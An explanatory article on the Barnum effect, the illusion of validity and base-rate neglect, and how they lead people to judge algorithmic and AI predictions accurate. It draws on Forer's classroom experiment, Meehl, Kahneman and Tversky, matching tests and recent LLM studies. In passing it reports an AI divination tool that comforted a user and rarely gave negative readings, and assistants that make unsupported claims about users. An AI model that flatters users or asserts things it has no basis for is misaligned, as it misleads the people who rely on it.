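# Mental models and cognitive biases in how people interpret algorithmic predictions

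## What is the difference between a prediction that seems accurate and one that is?

An algorithmic prediction is a statement about a person or an event that a computer procedure produces, or that someone claims it produced. Examples include a credit score, a hiring tool's estimate of how an applicant will perform, a chatbot's description of its user's personality, and the daily forecast in an astrology app. People often judge such statements accurate without any evidence that they are. Psychologists were already studying this habit in the 1940s, using personality tests and horoscopes. Much of what they found also applies to AI, because it concerns how people read predictions and depends little on how the predictions are made.

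AI fortune-telling is a clear example. In *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people in China who use generative AI for divination and read 1,842 posts and comments from related online communities. In one thread about an angle between Venus and the Moon that astrologers consider difficult, a user complained that the person they liked had been driving them crazy for two days. Another user called the reading "incredibly accurate" because something similar had happened to them the same day.

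Suppose the app had also displayed the forecast "This week you will hold back something you want to say to someone close to you." The user does hold back, and is impressed. This raises three separate questions.

- Does the statement fit? It does.
- Does it fit this person better than it fits other people? Probably not, since most people hold something back in most weeks.
- Did the method have any way of knowing? An app that works from a birth date and the positions of the planets has received no facts about the user's friendships.

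A user who is impressed by a prediction is reporting only its perceived accuracy, which is how correct a person judges a prediction to be, usually on a rating scale. A method's validity is how well its predictions match the traits or events they concern.

### Statements that fit everyone

It is easy to get a prediction that seems to fit, for example by asking repeatedly. A business owner told Ling and colleagues that when he disliked a reading, he made the tool repeat it "until I'm happy with it". After enough attempts, some reading will fit, however the tool produces it.

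Another way is to pick statements that are true of nearly everybody. The psychologist Bertram Forer, whose classroom experiment founded this line of research, wrote in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) that all vertebrates have two eyes, so this trait is useless for telling one vertebrate from another. A statement's base rate is the share of people or cases for which it is true anyway. When the base rate is close to 100%, a client's agreement with the statement is not evidence for the test that produced it.

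The client who agrees is right about the statement, though. In their review of the research up to that time, *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, Dickson and Kelly (1985) objected to the common view that people who accept general descriptions must be gullible or lack insight into themselves. People accept "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" because it is true of them, and they would mostly reject "You have two eyes, one brown and one grey". Their error comes afterwards, when they conclude that the test revealed something about them.

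Researchers who study how well people judge one another face the same difficulty. Someone who knows nothing about Tyler can still do well by describing a typical person, because Tyler, like most people, resembles the average. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* separates this normative accuracy from distinctive accuracy, which is knowledge of how Tyler in particular differs from others. One remedy is to subtract the average before comparing scores. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* converted each trait score into its distance from the mean for people of the same sex and broad age group. On that scale, a description of the average person is all zeros, so its resemblance to most people no longer counts as accuracy.

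### Right more often, and less informative

A prediction can be accurate without being informative. For example, a hypothetical tool might give every user the same statement, which is true of 90% of people. The tool would be right nine times in ten, but a user who knew the base rate would put the chance that the statement applied to them at 90% both before and after using it.

Tool B predicts that certain users have a trait that only 20% of people have. The prediction is right for 60% of those users and wrong for the other 40%. Before the prediction, a user's odds of having the trait (the chance of having it divided by the chance of lacking it) were 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. After it, they are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the prediction has multiplied the odds by six.

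| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of the statement | 90% | 20% |
| How often the statement is right | 90% | 60% |
| Odds before the prediction | 9 | 0.25 |
| Odds after the prediction | 9 | 1.5 |
| Change in the odds | none | sixfold |

To see where the six comes from, suppose 200 of 1,000 users have the trait, and Tool B picks 100 users, 60 with the trait and 40 without. It has picked 30% of those who have the trait (60 of 200) and 5% of those who don't (40 of 800), so it is six times as likely to pick a user who has the trait as one who doesn't. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. By Bayes's rule, the odds that a user has the trait after being picked equal the odds beforehand times this ratio. Tool A gives its statement to everyone, whether or not it is true of them, so its ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

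Tool B will still feel worse to its users. Of every 100 people who receive its statement, 40 have good reason to complain, compared with 10 for Tool A, so a company that relied on customer ratings would keep Tool A. Dickson and Kelly described a similar incentive among clinicians, who may get more praise from clients for vague interpretations than for accurate and specific ones.

Calibration, the match between confidence and the actual rate of being right, does not distinguish the tools either. If Tool A attaches "90% certain" to its statement and Tool B attaches "60% certain", both are perfectly calibrated, but only Tool B's statement is informative. This difference matters for reliance, which means acting on a system's advice rather than saying that one trusts it. One common measure of reliance, the weight of advice, records how far a person moves a first estimate towards the advice. Someone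 might rate Tool B poorly and still do well to act on its output in some decisions, whereas Tool A's output gives no one a reason to change a decision.

### Whether the method could have known

A prediction can also come true for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it. Forer pointed out that contradictory sets of premises can lead to the same prediction, so its success cannot show which premises are sound. A method's output can provide information about a person only if it depends on facts about that person.

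Sometimes people can inspect how a prediction was made. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026) built communication profiles of 20 people at one organisation from their meeting transcripts and group chats. A language model searched these records for examples of each trait in an established questionnaire, then scored every item from 1 to 5 and gave a short rationale with supporting excerpts. Each participant then read three replies to each of ten workplace scenarios, unlabelled and in random order. One reply was based on the inferred profile, one on the person's own questionnaire answers, and one on no personal information. Participants preferred the replies based on the inferred profile overall, although this varied a good deal between people and scenarios, and the model tended to overrate socially desirable traits. Because the comparison included a generic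 reply, the preference is some evidence that the profile fit the individual, which a rating of the profile alone could not have provided.

A model can have relevant information about a person and still predict poorly. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave models such as GPT-4 the text of 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences and compared the inferred traits with the speakers' own questionnaire scores. The highest correlation was 0.27, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, so the inferred scores accounted for at most about 7% of the variation between people. The models returned much the same scores on every run, so a user who asked twice might mistake consistency for accuracy.

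A system may also have a few facts about a person and go well beyond them. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave AI assistants some facts about a user, then asked them to do things like describe the user's home or say what stresses the user most. A separate evaluator checked whether the claims in each answer had any basis in those facts. A guess about someone's home can be correct even when nothing the assistant was given supports it.

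### How researchers measure the difference

The simplest way to measure how accurate a prediction seems is to ask people to rate how accurately it describes them. These ratings don't measure whether the prediction is correct, and some scales mix perceived accuracy with other judgements. The "believability" score in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), for example, averages ratings of a prediction's perceived validity, reliability, usefulness and personalisation. A prediction can therefore score higher because people find it more useful, even if it doesn't seem any more correct to them.

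People's ratings of a profile's accuracy may reveal little about its validity, as *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) shows. Its 33 participants each had a guided conversation with a language model and filled in a standard personality questionnaire. The two sets of trait scores correlated at between 0.38 and 0.58, so they shared roughly 14% to 34% of their variation and must often have described the same person differently. Yet participants rated the two profiles as equally accurate.

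Researchers can refine the test by asking people to rate how well a sketch describes them and how well it describes people in general. Dickson and Kelly reviewed several experiments in which people rated a general-purpose sketch as truer of themselves than of others. The gap shows that they believed the sketch distinguished them, but they could not check this because they had no direct access to other people's inner lives. The wording of the question also matters. When Roger Greene asked students directly in 1977 whether such a sketch described them as unique individuals, they said it did not, although they considered it accurate.

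Other experimenters compare real reports with bogus ones. In a study that the same review covers, Harris and Greene gave students their true results from a personality inventory, a version with the scores inverted, and a general-purpose sketch. Students rated the general sketch the most accurate of the three and the least individual. Judged by the accuracy ratings alone, the sketch would have seemed the best test.

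The matching test avoids this problem because it doesn't use ratings. Each person receives two unlabelled profiles made by the same method, their own and someone else's, and has to say which is theirs. If the method produces vague or flattering profiles, both will be vague or flattering, and an impressive name on the cover will help both equally. Only information about the particular person can raise the success rate above chance.

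If 100 people choose between two profiles by guessing, the expected number of correct choices is 50. The standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves the result, is the square root of 100 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is 5. Guessing will therefore give between 40 and 60 correct choices about 19 times in 20. A score of 55 is unremarkable, but a score of 65 or higher, at least three standard errors above chance, would occur by luck less than once in 500 attempts. Luck moves the percentage more in smaller samples. With 25 people, the standard error is 2.5 correct choices, or ten percentage points, twice what it is with 100.

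Wyman and Vyse (2008), in *Science versus the stars*, tested 52 college students using a computer-generated astrological chart and a standard personality questionnaire. For each method, students saw their own summary next to another student's and tried to pick their own. They picked the right horoscope 46% of the time and the right questionnaire profile 79% of the time, according to Vyse, in *Why Are Millennials Turning to Astrology?*. With 52 people, chance gives 26 correct choices with a standard error of 3.6. The horoscope result, about 24, is within one standard error of chance, and the questionnaire result, about 41, is more than four standard errors above it. The 79% could mean that 58% of the students recognised themselves and the other 42% guessed, half of them correctly. The Barnum effect, the tendency to rate general descriptions as accurate accounts of oneself specifically, raised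 the accuracy ratings of both kinds of summary.

When people try to pick out their own profile from a set, failure is harder to interpret than success. The psychology blogger Neuroskeptic noted in *Psychology vs Astrology* (2012) that students at one college may be much alike, so some may have had to choose between two nearly identical profiles. People may also fail to recognise a sound description. In a test of astrology that Shawn Carlson published in 1985, participants could not pick out even their own questionnaire results. Robert Currey, who defends astrology, objects in his critique *Science versus the Stars* that the horoscopes were harder to judge because they contained 29 statements, while the questionnaire profiles had only five dimensions. His objection to the comparison is fair, but it is not evidence that the horoscopes held any information.

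Currey also objects that the questionnaire profile condensed what the students had said about themselves three weeks earlier, so recognising it took little skill. A pass therefore shows that the profile contains information about the person, but not that it can forecast what the person will do. To test that, somebody has to record the predictions in advance and compare the outcomes with the base rate.

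Someone other than the person described can also do the choosing. *Rigorous idiography* suggests having a therapist match four clients to narratives that the clients wrote about themselves. There are 24 ways to pair them, so a guesser would get all four right about 4% of the time.

### Where the impression comes from

Three things can make a prediction seem more accurate without making it more valid. The first is wording. A Barnum statement is general or vague enough to fit most people, which leaves each reader to supply the particulars. The second is agreement among the clues behind the prediction, which makes people more confident than the clues justify. Psychologists call this the illusion of validity. The third is what people believe about the prediction's source. Their mental model of a system, meaning their working beliefs about what it does, how it does it and where it fails, affects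 how they read its output. Cognitive biases, systematic tendencies to judge in ways the evidence does not support, contribute to all three.

Mental models of similar tools can differ sharply. Ling and colleagues interviewed one person who valued AI readings as neutral, since a human fortune-teller might say what clients want to hear, and another who had noticed that the AI comforted her and rarely gave a negative result. Some people have no clear idea how a system reaches its answers, which may add to its authority. The anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari, writing in Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026), compare chatbots with oracles that draw on chance, such as opening a Bible at random, and argue that people grant both authority partly because nobody can see how the answer came about.

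## Why do people accept vague descriptions of themselves as accurate?

Wording can make a description seem accurate even when its author knows nothing about the reader. A night-club graphologist, who claimed to read character from handwriting, told Forer that his work had a scientific basis because his clients agreed with his readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could produce a reading blindfolded and get just as much agreement. He used the term "personal validation" for checking a test by asking clients whether its results are right. In an experiment published in 1949, he showed his introductory psychology class that this kind of check proves little about a test's accuracy.

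### Forer's classroom experiment

Forer's students had heard him talk about his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a questionnaire about hobbies, reading, job duties and secret hopes, and asked to take it. All 39 filled it in. A week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of their 13 statements from an astrology book he found at a newsstand. The class had a quiz due that day, so he could seat the students two places apart without arousing suspicion, and nobody saw a neighbour's sketch.

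After reading the sketch, the students rated how well the questionnaire revealed personality and how well the sketch revealed their own basic characteristics, each from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). The average was 4.31 for the questionnaire and 4.26 for the sketch. The students then marked each of the sketch's 13 statements true, false or uncertain, and on average marked 10.2 of them true. When Forer read out the first statement and asked who had something similar, every hand went up and the class burst out laughing. At least a third of the students wanted copies to try the trick on friends.

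Three weeks later, Forer asked the students to write down their ratings from memory, on the pretext that he had erased the names from the originals. Of the 32 who took part, eight remembered giving the sketch a lower rating than they had, and none remembered giving a higher one. Errors in recalling the questionnaire rating went in both directions, with two students remembering a higher rating and three a lower one. Forer attributed the lower remembered ratings of the sketch to injured self-esteem. If he was right, people recalling a bogus reading may understate how convincing they found it.

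Later experimenters mostly kept Forer's procedure. As Dickson and Kelly describe it, people take a test, wait while someone supposedly scores it, receive a profile and rate its accuracy. Most call the profile good or excellent.

### Where the name came from

Meehl (1956) proposed the term "Barnum effect" in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*. He complained that many reports on psychiatric patients resembled what his colleague Donald Paterson called "personality description after the manner of P. T. Barnum", the American circus owner. Meehl wanted the term to stigmatise procedures whose descriptions fit the patient mainly because they are trivial. For example, he wrote that it is not very illuminating to learn that a known psychiatric patient has some trouble relating emotionally to others.

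Meehl used simple arithmetic to show why trivial statements about patients can be more accurate than statements based on a test. In one of his examples, 10% of a clinic's patients are psychotic, and a test correctly identifies 85% of them but wrongly flags 15% of the rest. Among 1,000 patients, the test misses 15 of the 100 who are psychotic and flags 135 of the 900 who are not, which makes 150 mistakes. A psychologist who ignored the test and called nobody psychotic would make only 100. Similarly, if 90% of patients had a trait, following an equally good test would lead to 150 mistakes, while attributing the trait to everybody would lead to 100. When base rates are this extreme, relying on a moderately valid test makes a report wrong more often, so a psychologist who wants to avoid mistakes has a strong reason to write what is true of nearly all patients.

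Meehl's definition also covers riskier claims hidden among safe ones. Forer reprinted a personality sketch that Paterson used to present at luncheon clubs. Most of its claims were safe, such as that the listener worries at times but not to excess, likes meeting people and daydreams. But it ended with the claim that the listener would never have succeeded in pure research such as physics or neurology. Someone who has just recognised their own daydreaming in the sketch may accept the claim about research as well.

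Psychologists have since explained the name "Barnum effect" in two ways. Dickson and Kelly trace it to Barnum's formula of having a little something for everybody, which implies that the effect comes from the statements. In *Students' Sophistication Level and Confidence in Testing Procedures Predicts Susceptibility to the Barnum Effect*, Rutledge (1995) traces it to a saying associated with Barnum, "There's a sucker born every minute", which implies that the effect comes from the people who believe the statements. Psychologists have argued ever since over which of these is the source.

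### Four kinds of Barnum statement

Dickson and Kelly use a classification that the psychologist Norman Sundberg published in 1955. The last column of the table pairs each kind with a similar statement from Forer's sketch and shows how many of his 39 students marked it true.

| Kind | Example | Why readers accept it | Similar statement in Forer's sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | "You enjoy a certain amount of change and variety in life" | Readers decide for themselves what "a certain amount" is | Prefers some change and variety (37) |
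| Double-headed | "You are generally cheerful and optimistic but get depressed at times" | It covers opposite possibilities | Sociable at times, reserved at others (34) |
| Typical of the group | "You find that study is not always easy" | Nearly everyone in the reader's group could agree | Sometimes doubts a decision (38) |
| Favourable | "You are forceful and well-liked by others" | Readers would like it to be true | Takes pride in thinking independently (34) |

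Two people who accept the same vague statement may be agreeing to different things. One reader might take "change and variety" to mean a new job every year, and another a different route to work. A double-headed statement, such as one that says the reader is sometimes cheerful and sometimes low, is hard to reject because it is false only for someone who is never cheerful or never low. An author can write a statement that is typical of a group knowing only who will take the test. A tool with only student users could safely tell all of them "You find that study is not always easy", though this would impress few pensioners.

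Unlike the other three kinds, favourable statements may be false for many of the people who accept them. For example, at most half of students can be more forceful than most other students.

### What makes people more accepting

People tend to accept a general description of themselves more readily when they are told it is specifically for them. In 1972 Snyder and Larson told one group of students this about a description, and told another group that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it more accurate. Several later experiments gave the same result, according to Dickson and Kelly. Two others found no significant difference, although most of their comparisons were in the same direction.

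In a related experiment, Davies (*Evaluation of Self-Relevant Information*, 1997) showed 71 college students personality statements either as test items or as feedback. The students rated the statements as more accurate when they were presented as feedback. Agreement with a test item indicates how true people think a statement is when nobody has told them it applies to them, so part of the students' acceptance of the feedback came from the belief that somebody had assessed them.

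People also prefer flattering descriptions. In Sundberg's 1955 study, favourable statements outnumbered unfavourable ones by five to one in the descriptions people accepted most, and by two to one in those they accepted least. Other researchers then deliberately varied how favourable the descriptions were and found the same preference. Dickson and Kelly report only one exception, a 1973 experiment in which judges scored the students' comments and the students gave no ratings themselves. Two later studies that asked for ratings found the usual preference.

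Flattery itself is less clearly responsible, because favourable statements may also be true of more people. "You have a good disposition" probably fits more people than "You have a bad disposition" does. Rutledge notes that when Snyder and Shenkel allowed for base rates in 1976, they no longer found a significant difference between favourable and unfavourable profiles. Rutledge gave 35 students either Forer's sketch or a more flattering version, and they did not rate the flattering one as significantly more accurate. With so few students, and with ratings already high, he could easily have missed a modest effect. The source's status matters more for unfavourable descriptions, which people accept more readily from someone of high status.

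The type of test matters little. Snyder reported in 1974 that students rated identical profiles 4.54 on average when they thought the profiles came from a projective test, in which people respond to ambiguous material such as inkblots. The averages were 4.36 for an interview and 4.22 for a standard questionnaire. Richards and Merrens had found the same order three years earlier, but their differences were not statistically significant. Collins and colleagues compared a valid personality test with a satirical one. The profiles' average ratings, 4.06 and 3.84, did not differ significantly, although the groups had only 16 and 13 members. In another experiment, students thought more highly of a profile when the questionnaire behind it was short than when it was long.

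Dickson and Kelly conclude that there is a weak trend in favour of projective tests and no reliable difference between computer and human scoring. People also accept vague profiles that they believe come from palmistry or Tarot cards, according to a 1991 article from the Center for Inquiry.

Research on who accepts Barnum profiles most readily has had mixed results. People with a strong need for approval tend to accept favourable descriptions more than others do, and in one study they accepted unfavourable ones less. Some researchers found higher acceptance among people who think outside forces control their lives, but others did not. Most researchers found no difference between men and women.

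Confidence in testing may matter more. Rutledge asked his students beforehand how much they would trust an interpretation from a clinician or a computer. The more confident half rated their profiles 86% accurate on average, compared with 72% for the less confident half. But Hinrichsen and Bradley had found in 1974 that students rated a general profile about equally accurate whether their opinion of personality tests was low or high.

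Most of these participants were students, so the results may not apply to everyone. In 1958 Ross Stagner reported that industrial supervisors and personnel managers accepted Barnum descriptions as readily as students did. *Gullibility and Psychometrics* (Hunt and Biggs, 2011), however, concluded that employees may be less gullible about false descriptions than researchers often report. Students can still be fooled. In *Time to Write Off Handwriting Analysis of Personality*, Wegbreit (2025) gave an introductory psychology class a fake profile supposedly based on handwriting, and it fooled them.

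### Are these readers gullible?

Forer thought people accept vague descriptions of themselves because they are gullible. He subtitled his paper "a classroom demonstration of gullibility" and wrote that the data clearly showed the group "had been gulled". In 1980, Marks and Kammann found that students would accept even specific and inaccurate feedback to some degree, and concluded that the Barnum effect relies heavily on suggestion.

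Layne and several other psychologists argued in the late 1970s that gullibility was too simple an explanation. They said people accept some statements because the wording leaves room for their own interpretation, some because they describe desirable qualities, and some because they are true of most people. The students in experiments by Greene and by Harris and Greene do not look especially gullible, since they called a general sketch accurate but not specific to them. Greene's students also recognised that the sketch would fit any of their classmates equally well.

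The conclusions readers draw from a vague description are easier to assess one at a time, starting with "this fits me". People who defend readers' judgment are mostly right about this one. Forer's students read their sketch with some care. Of the 39 students, 38 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, but only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic, and 18 said they could not tell. Students who marked more statements true also rated the sketch higher, as they should have.

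Suggestion probably still plays some part, because Davies's students judged statements to be more accurate when they read them as feedback than when they read them as test items. Rutledge also cites work by Baucom and Greene showing that many commonly used profiles are true of considerably fewer people than researchers had assumed. So people who accept those profiles in full must sometimes be accepting false statements.

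People may then conclude that a description fits them better than it fits others, but experiments on this seem to conflict. Greene's students denied it when he asked them directly, whereas students who rated a sketch separately for themselves and for people in general gave ratings that implied it. Dickson and Kelly suggest that a direct question may itself prompt people to consider that a description can be accurate without being specific to them. If so, people can make this distinction but often don't think of it. Students' unprompted comments about their profiles support this, since they seldom distinguish between accuracy and specificity.

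Rutledge found a strong correlation, 0.76, between his students' ratings of accuracy and uniqueness, and thought that this contradicted Harris and Greene. But the correlation means only that students who gave a higher rating for one tended to give a higher rating for the other. They could all have rated uniqueness lower than accuracy, and the averages suggest that many did. In the more confident half of the class, the average uniqueness rating was 3.9, about 73% of the way up a scale from 1 to 5, while the accuracy rating was 86%. In the other half, the figures were about 53% and 72%. The scales differ, so this comparison is rough. Rutledge also asked a leading question, in which he told students that someone had tried to create a profile that fit them as unique individuals.

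People accept vague descriptions of themselves as accurate partly because, as Forer observed, they recognise a trait in themselves while overlooking it in others. The mistake is understandable, since a student who sometimes doubts her decisions doesn't know that 38 of the 39 people in the room would admit to the same doubts.

People err most clearly when they conclude from a description that the method behind it works. Forer's students rated the sketch partly by how many of its statements they accepted, but their ratings of the questionnaire had no significant relation to that number. The student who accepted the fewest statements, five, gave the sketch a 2 but the questionnaire a 4. Thirteen students called the questionnaire perfect, but only two had marked all 13 statements true, so at least 11 gave it top marks after rejecting or doubting part of its result. Forer concluded that people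 approved of the test once they reached a certain minimum of agreement, and that any further agreement or disagreement hardly mattered.

Even a student who counted the statements they accepted would have needed the base rate to interpret the total. The class accepted about 78% of the 13 statements on average, so a sketch written for a stranger would also score about ten. A score of ten was therefore no evidence that the questionnaire worked.

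People can mistakenly put more faith in a personality test after it gives them a bogus profile. Hinrichsen and Bradley asked students how accurately personality tests describe people, both before and after giving them a Barnum profile. Opinions rose among both those who had been doubtful at first and those who had been favourable. Dickson and Kelly list several more studies in which bogus feedback increased people's faith in the test and in the person interpreting it.

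*Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024) reports a much larger replication, in which 2,269 psychology undergraduates from five cohorts took a brief fake test online before their first course on psychological measurement. Eighty-five per cent rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work as psychologists. The students had not yet studied how to evaluate a test, so the result does not show how trained psychologists would respond.

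### Comparing real reports with bogus ones

Studies that use only bogus profiles show how easily people accept a description, but not whether they would accept a genuine one more readily. To find that out, researchers have to collect judgements of both.

*Computer assessment of personality*, a 1986 experiment, showed each participant one of four descriptions three weeks after the first session: a list of their own traits, a list of another person's traits, a computer-written profile based on their own traits, or a profile based on someone else's. Participants rated descriptions of other people as highly as descriptions of themselves, and they rated the written profiles no higher than the plain lists. The experimenters attributed this result to general gullibility rather than the impressiveness of psychological tests.

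People are better at recognising their own description when they can compare it with another. In *Science versus the stars*, this was true of students' questionnaire profiles but not of their horoscopes. How accurate the students rated their horoscopes did not depend on whether astrologers regard their star sign as favourable or unfavourable, so flattery does not explain why they liked them.

How hard it is for people to recognise their own personality profile depends partly on the bogus profile it is compared with. In 1979 Greene, Harris and Macon gave students their true results from a personality inventory along with a version with the scores reversed. Senior and graduate students could reliably pick the true one. Second-year students could not do so in the first experiment, which included only 17 of them, but succeeded in another. They were better at recognising their results on a test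 of abilities, perhaps because they already knew from marks and exams where they were strong. A reversed profile is fairly easy to reject, since a very shy person will read that he is very outgoing, whereas another student's profile may differ from his own in only a few places.

Prince and Guastello (1990), in *The Barnum Effect in a Computerized Rorschach Interpretation System*, used the same approach to evaluate a program that wrote psychological reports from the Rorschach inkblot test. Twelve psychiatric outpatients took the test, and four psychiatrists rated the accuracy of real and bogus reports on each of their own patients. The program provided only 5% discriminating power for any one patient, and 60% of its statements described typical characteristics of outpatients. Meehl had made a similar complaint about reports by human psychologists.

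The psychiatrists were judging other people, so they had no vanity of their own to satisfy. They also knew many outpatients and could have noticed when a statement was common among them, which Forer's students had little chance to do. The percentages are uncertain because the study had only 12 patients and four psychiatrists, and they apply to one program from the 1980s.

The bogus report is needed because a single accuracy score can mislead. Suppose clinicians rate 80% of the statements in a program's reports as correct, but also rate 75% as correct when the reports are about the wrong patients. The program's information about the individual then accounts for only five percentage points. If a company advertised the 80% figure, that figure would mostly reflect the base rate.

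A report on a randomly chosen patient is still a weak comparison, because it may contain a few unusual claims that are obviously wrong. *Relative User Ratings Of MMPI-2 Computer-Based Test Interpretations* describes a stricter test of eight commercial programs that interpret the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire widely used in clinics. Clinicians were assigned to rate either a program's real report on one of their clients or a report the program had generated from the most typical profile for their clinical setting. The typical report has few unusual claims to give it away, and it benefits fully from base rates because it describes what is common in that setting. If a program's real reports are rated no higher than the typical one, clinicians could have done as well with a description of their average patient.

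## Why do people grow confident in weak predictions?

Vague wording can make a poor prediction convincing, but people also become confident in definite, checkable predictions that turn out to be inaccurate, including their own. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman noticed this during his national service in the Israeli army, where he helped assess candidates for officer training. In one test, eight strangers had to use a long log to get over a six-foot wall without touching the wall. Kahneman and a colleague noted who took charge, who gave up and who lost his temper, and felt they were seeing each man's true nature. In *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, Kahneman (2011) recalls that they readily declared one man a future star and another a certain failure.

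Every few months the assessors compared their forecasts with the judgements of commanders at the officer-training school, and found that the forecasts were little better than blind guesses. Yet they felt as sure as before when they assessed the next candidates. Kahneman named this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity, by analogy with visual illusions, which stay compelling even when the viewer knows they are false.

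### Predicting by resemblance

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later proposed, in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), that people predict whichever outcome most resembles the evidence, a shortcut they called representativeness. People then judge how certain they should be by how good the match is. The shortcut often works because the outcome that best fits the evidence is often the most likely one. It fails when the outcome's base rate is low or the evidence is unreliable, because neither changes how good the match looks.

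Their best-known example is a sketch of a student called Tom W., supposedly written by a psychologist during Tom's last year of high school. It describes him as intelligent but not creative, fond of order, prone to corny puns and uninterested in other people. One group of 65 people ranked nine fields of graduate study by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. A second group of 114 psychology graduate students ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The two sets of average ranks correlated at 0.97.

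A third group had estimated each field's share of all graduate students. These estimates correlated at −0.65 with the judgements of likelihood, so the psychology students tended to rank smaller fields as more likely. More than 95% of them thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although the third group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students.

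The psychology students themselves considered the evidence weak. They had read that the sketch came from projective tests, and their median estimate was that predictions based on such tests would name the right field 23% of the time. Their predictions should therefore have stayed close to the base rates.

Kahneman and Tversky then varied how much accuracy people expected. They told one group that students like them made correct predictions from such sketches in about 55% of cases, and told another group 27%. On average, the first group gave their top choice a 70% chance of being right, and the second group gave theirs 56%, about twice the rate they had been told. The lower figure reduced confidence somewhat, but it did not move the rankings any closer to the base rates. Both groups knew the base rates well enough to use them. When they predicted a student's field without a description, their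 rankings followed the sizes of the fields fairly closely.

Another experiment gave people the base rate. Participants read short descriptions of men drawn from a set of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. Half the participants believed the set held 30 engineers, and the other half believed it held 70. By Bayes's rule, a description that justifies an estimate of 50% in the first case justifies about 84% in the second. The participants' average estimates were 50% and 55%.

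One description was deliberately useless. It said that a man called Dick was 30, married, able, motivated and well liked. The median estimate was 50% in both groups. Participants correctly answered 30% or 70% when they had no description, so a few irrelevant facts were enough to make them abandon a figure they otherwise used properly.

People do not always neglect base rates this badly. Kahneman and Tversky used descriptions that called up strong stereotypes, and they expected people to pay more attention to base rates when the outcome is a cut-off on a scale, such as winning a fellowship. Chan and Feldman (2024), in *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, planned to repeat the 1973 studies with about 1,300 Americans, but the results they posted with the plan are simulated placeholders.

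### How far a prediction should go

Resemblance also makes people predict outcomes that are too extreme. Suppose a hiring test has a correlation of 0.3 with later job performance, and an applicant scores two standard deviations above average. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, and only about 2% of people score two or more above it. If both the test score and the performance are expressed in standard deviations from their averages, the best straight-line prediction is

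predicted performance = correlation × test score = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

The applicant should therefore perform better than about 73% of people, even though they tested better than 98%. This prediction also has a wide margin of error. If the scores follow a bell curve, performance will vary around 0.6 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95. The applicant has about a 7% chance of performing at least as well as they tested, and about a one-in-four chance of performing below average.

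People who are extreme on one measure tend to be less extreme on any other measure that correlates with it imperfectly, a pattern called regression to the mean. Part of an extreme test score usually comes from luck, or from abilities that matter for the test but not for the job. Someone who predicts by resemblance overlooks this and expects an outstanding score to lead to an outstanding career.

In one of the 1973 experiments, three groups predicted the grade averages of ten students from one percentile score per student. All three groups saw the same scores, but each was told that the scores measured something different.

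| What the score supposedly measured | How widely the predicted grades spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| The student's grades that year | 0.91 |
| Mental concentration, on a test that varied with sleep and mood | 0.87 |
| Sense of humour, which predicted grades only loosely | 0.69 |

The first group was only converting one scale into another, so a wide spread of predictions was right. The second group should have kept its predictions much closer to the average, because the same student could score very differently after a bad night, but it hardly did. The third group's predictions were closer to the average than the second group's, but still not close enough.

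Experienced assessors also made predictions that varied too widely for their accuracy. Members of the Israeli army's Officer Selection Board predicted the final training grades of more than 200 candidates. They all knew of research showing that their predictions correlated with results at only about 0.2 to 0.4. Their predictions should therefore have spread only 20% to 40% as widely as the real grades, but the two distributions were almost identical, except that the assessors predicted too few failures. A correlation in that range is better than Kahneman's recollection of near-useless forecasts suggests, but it still accounts for only 4% to 16% of the variation in grades.

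People are also most confident when they predict extreme outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky report that people feel very sure predicting outstanding success, less sure predicting utter failure, and least sure predicting a mediocre result. Because predictions that ignore regression to the mean are furthest off at the extremes, people tend to be most confident in the predictions most likely to be badly wrong.

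Training in statistics did not prevent this. Kahneman and Tversky asked 108 psychology graduate students for a range that would probably contain the true IQ of a randomly chosen person who had scored 140 on a test. A score that high is more likely to reflect good luck than bad, so the range should sit mostly below 140. Only 24 students centred their range below 140, while 73 centred it on 140. The same students were told about flight instructors who had found that trainees usually flew worse after being praised for an excellent manoeuvre. None of the students suggested that an excellent manoeuvre is usually followed by a more ordinary one, whatever the instructor says.

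### When clues agree because they overlap

If confidence comes from a good match between the evidence and the prediction, it should rise when all the evidence points the same way. People are indeed more confident predicting a B average for a student with two Bs than for one with an A and a C. But clues can agree because they measure the same thing, and then the second clue adds little information.

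Suppose two tests each correlate *r* with an outcome and *ρ* with each other. The correlation between the outcome and the best combination of the two tests is

R = r × √(2 / (1 + ρ)).

The best combination here is the average of the two scores. Independent tests often err in opposite directions, so averaging cancels some of their errors, but it leaves the errors that overlapping tests tend to share. The average of two standardised scores has a variance of (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is their correlation, so a larger ρ leaves more noise in the average.

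| | Independent tests | Overlapping tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of each test with the outcome | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correlation between the tests | 0 | 0.8 |
| Joint correlation with the outcome | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Share of the variation in outcomes explained | 32% | 18% |
| Spread of the gap between a person's two scores, in standard deviations | 1.41 | 0.63 |

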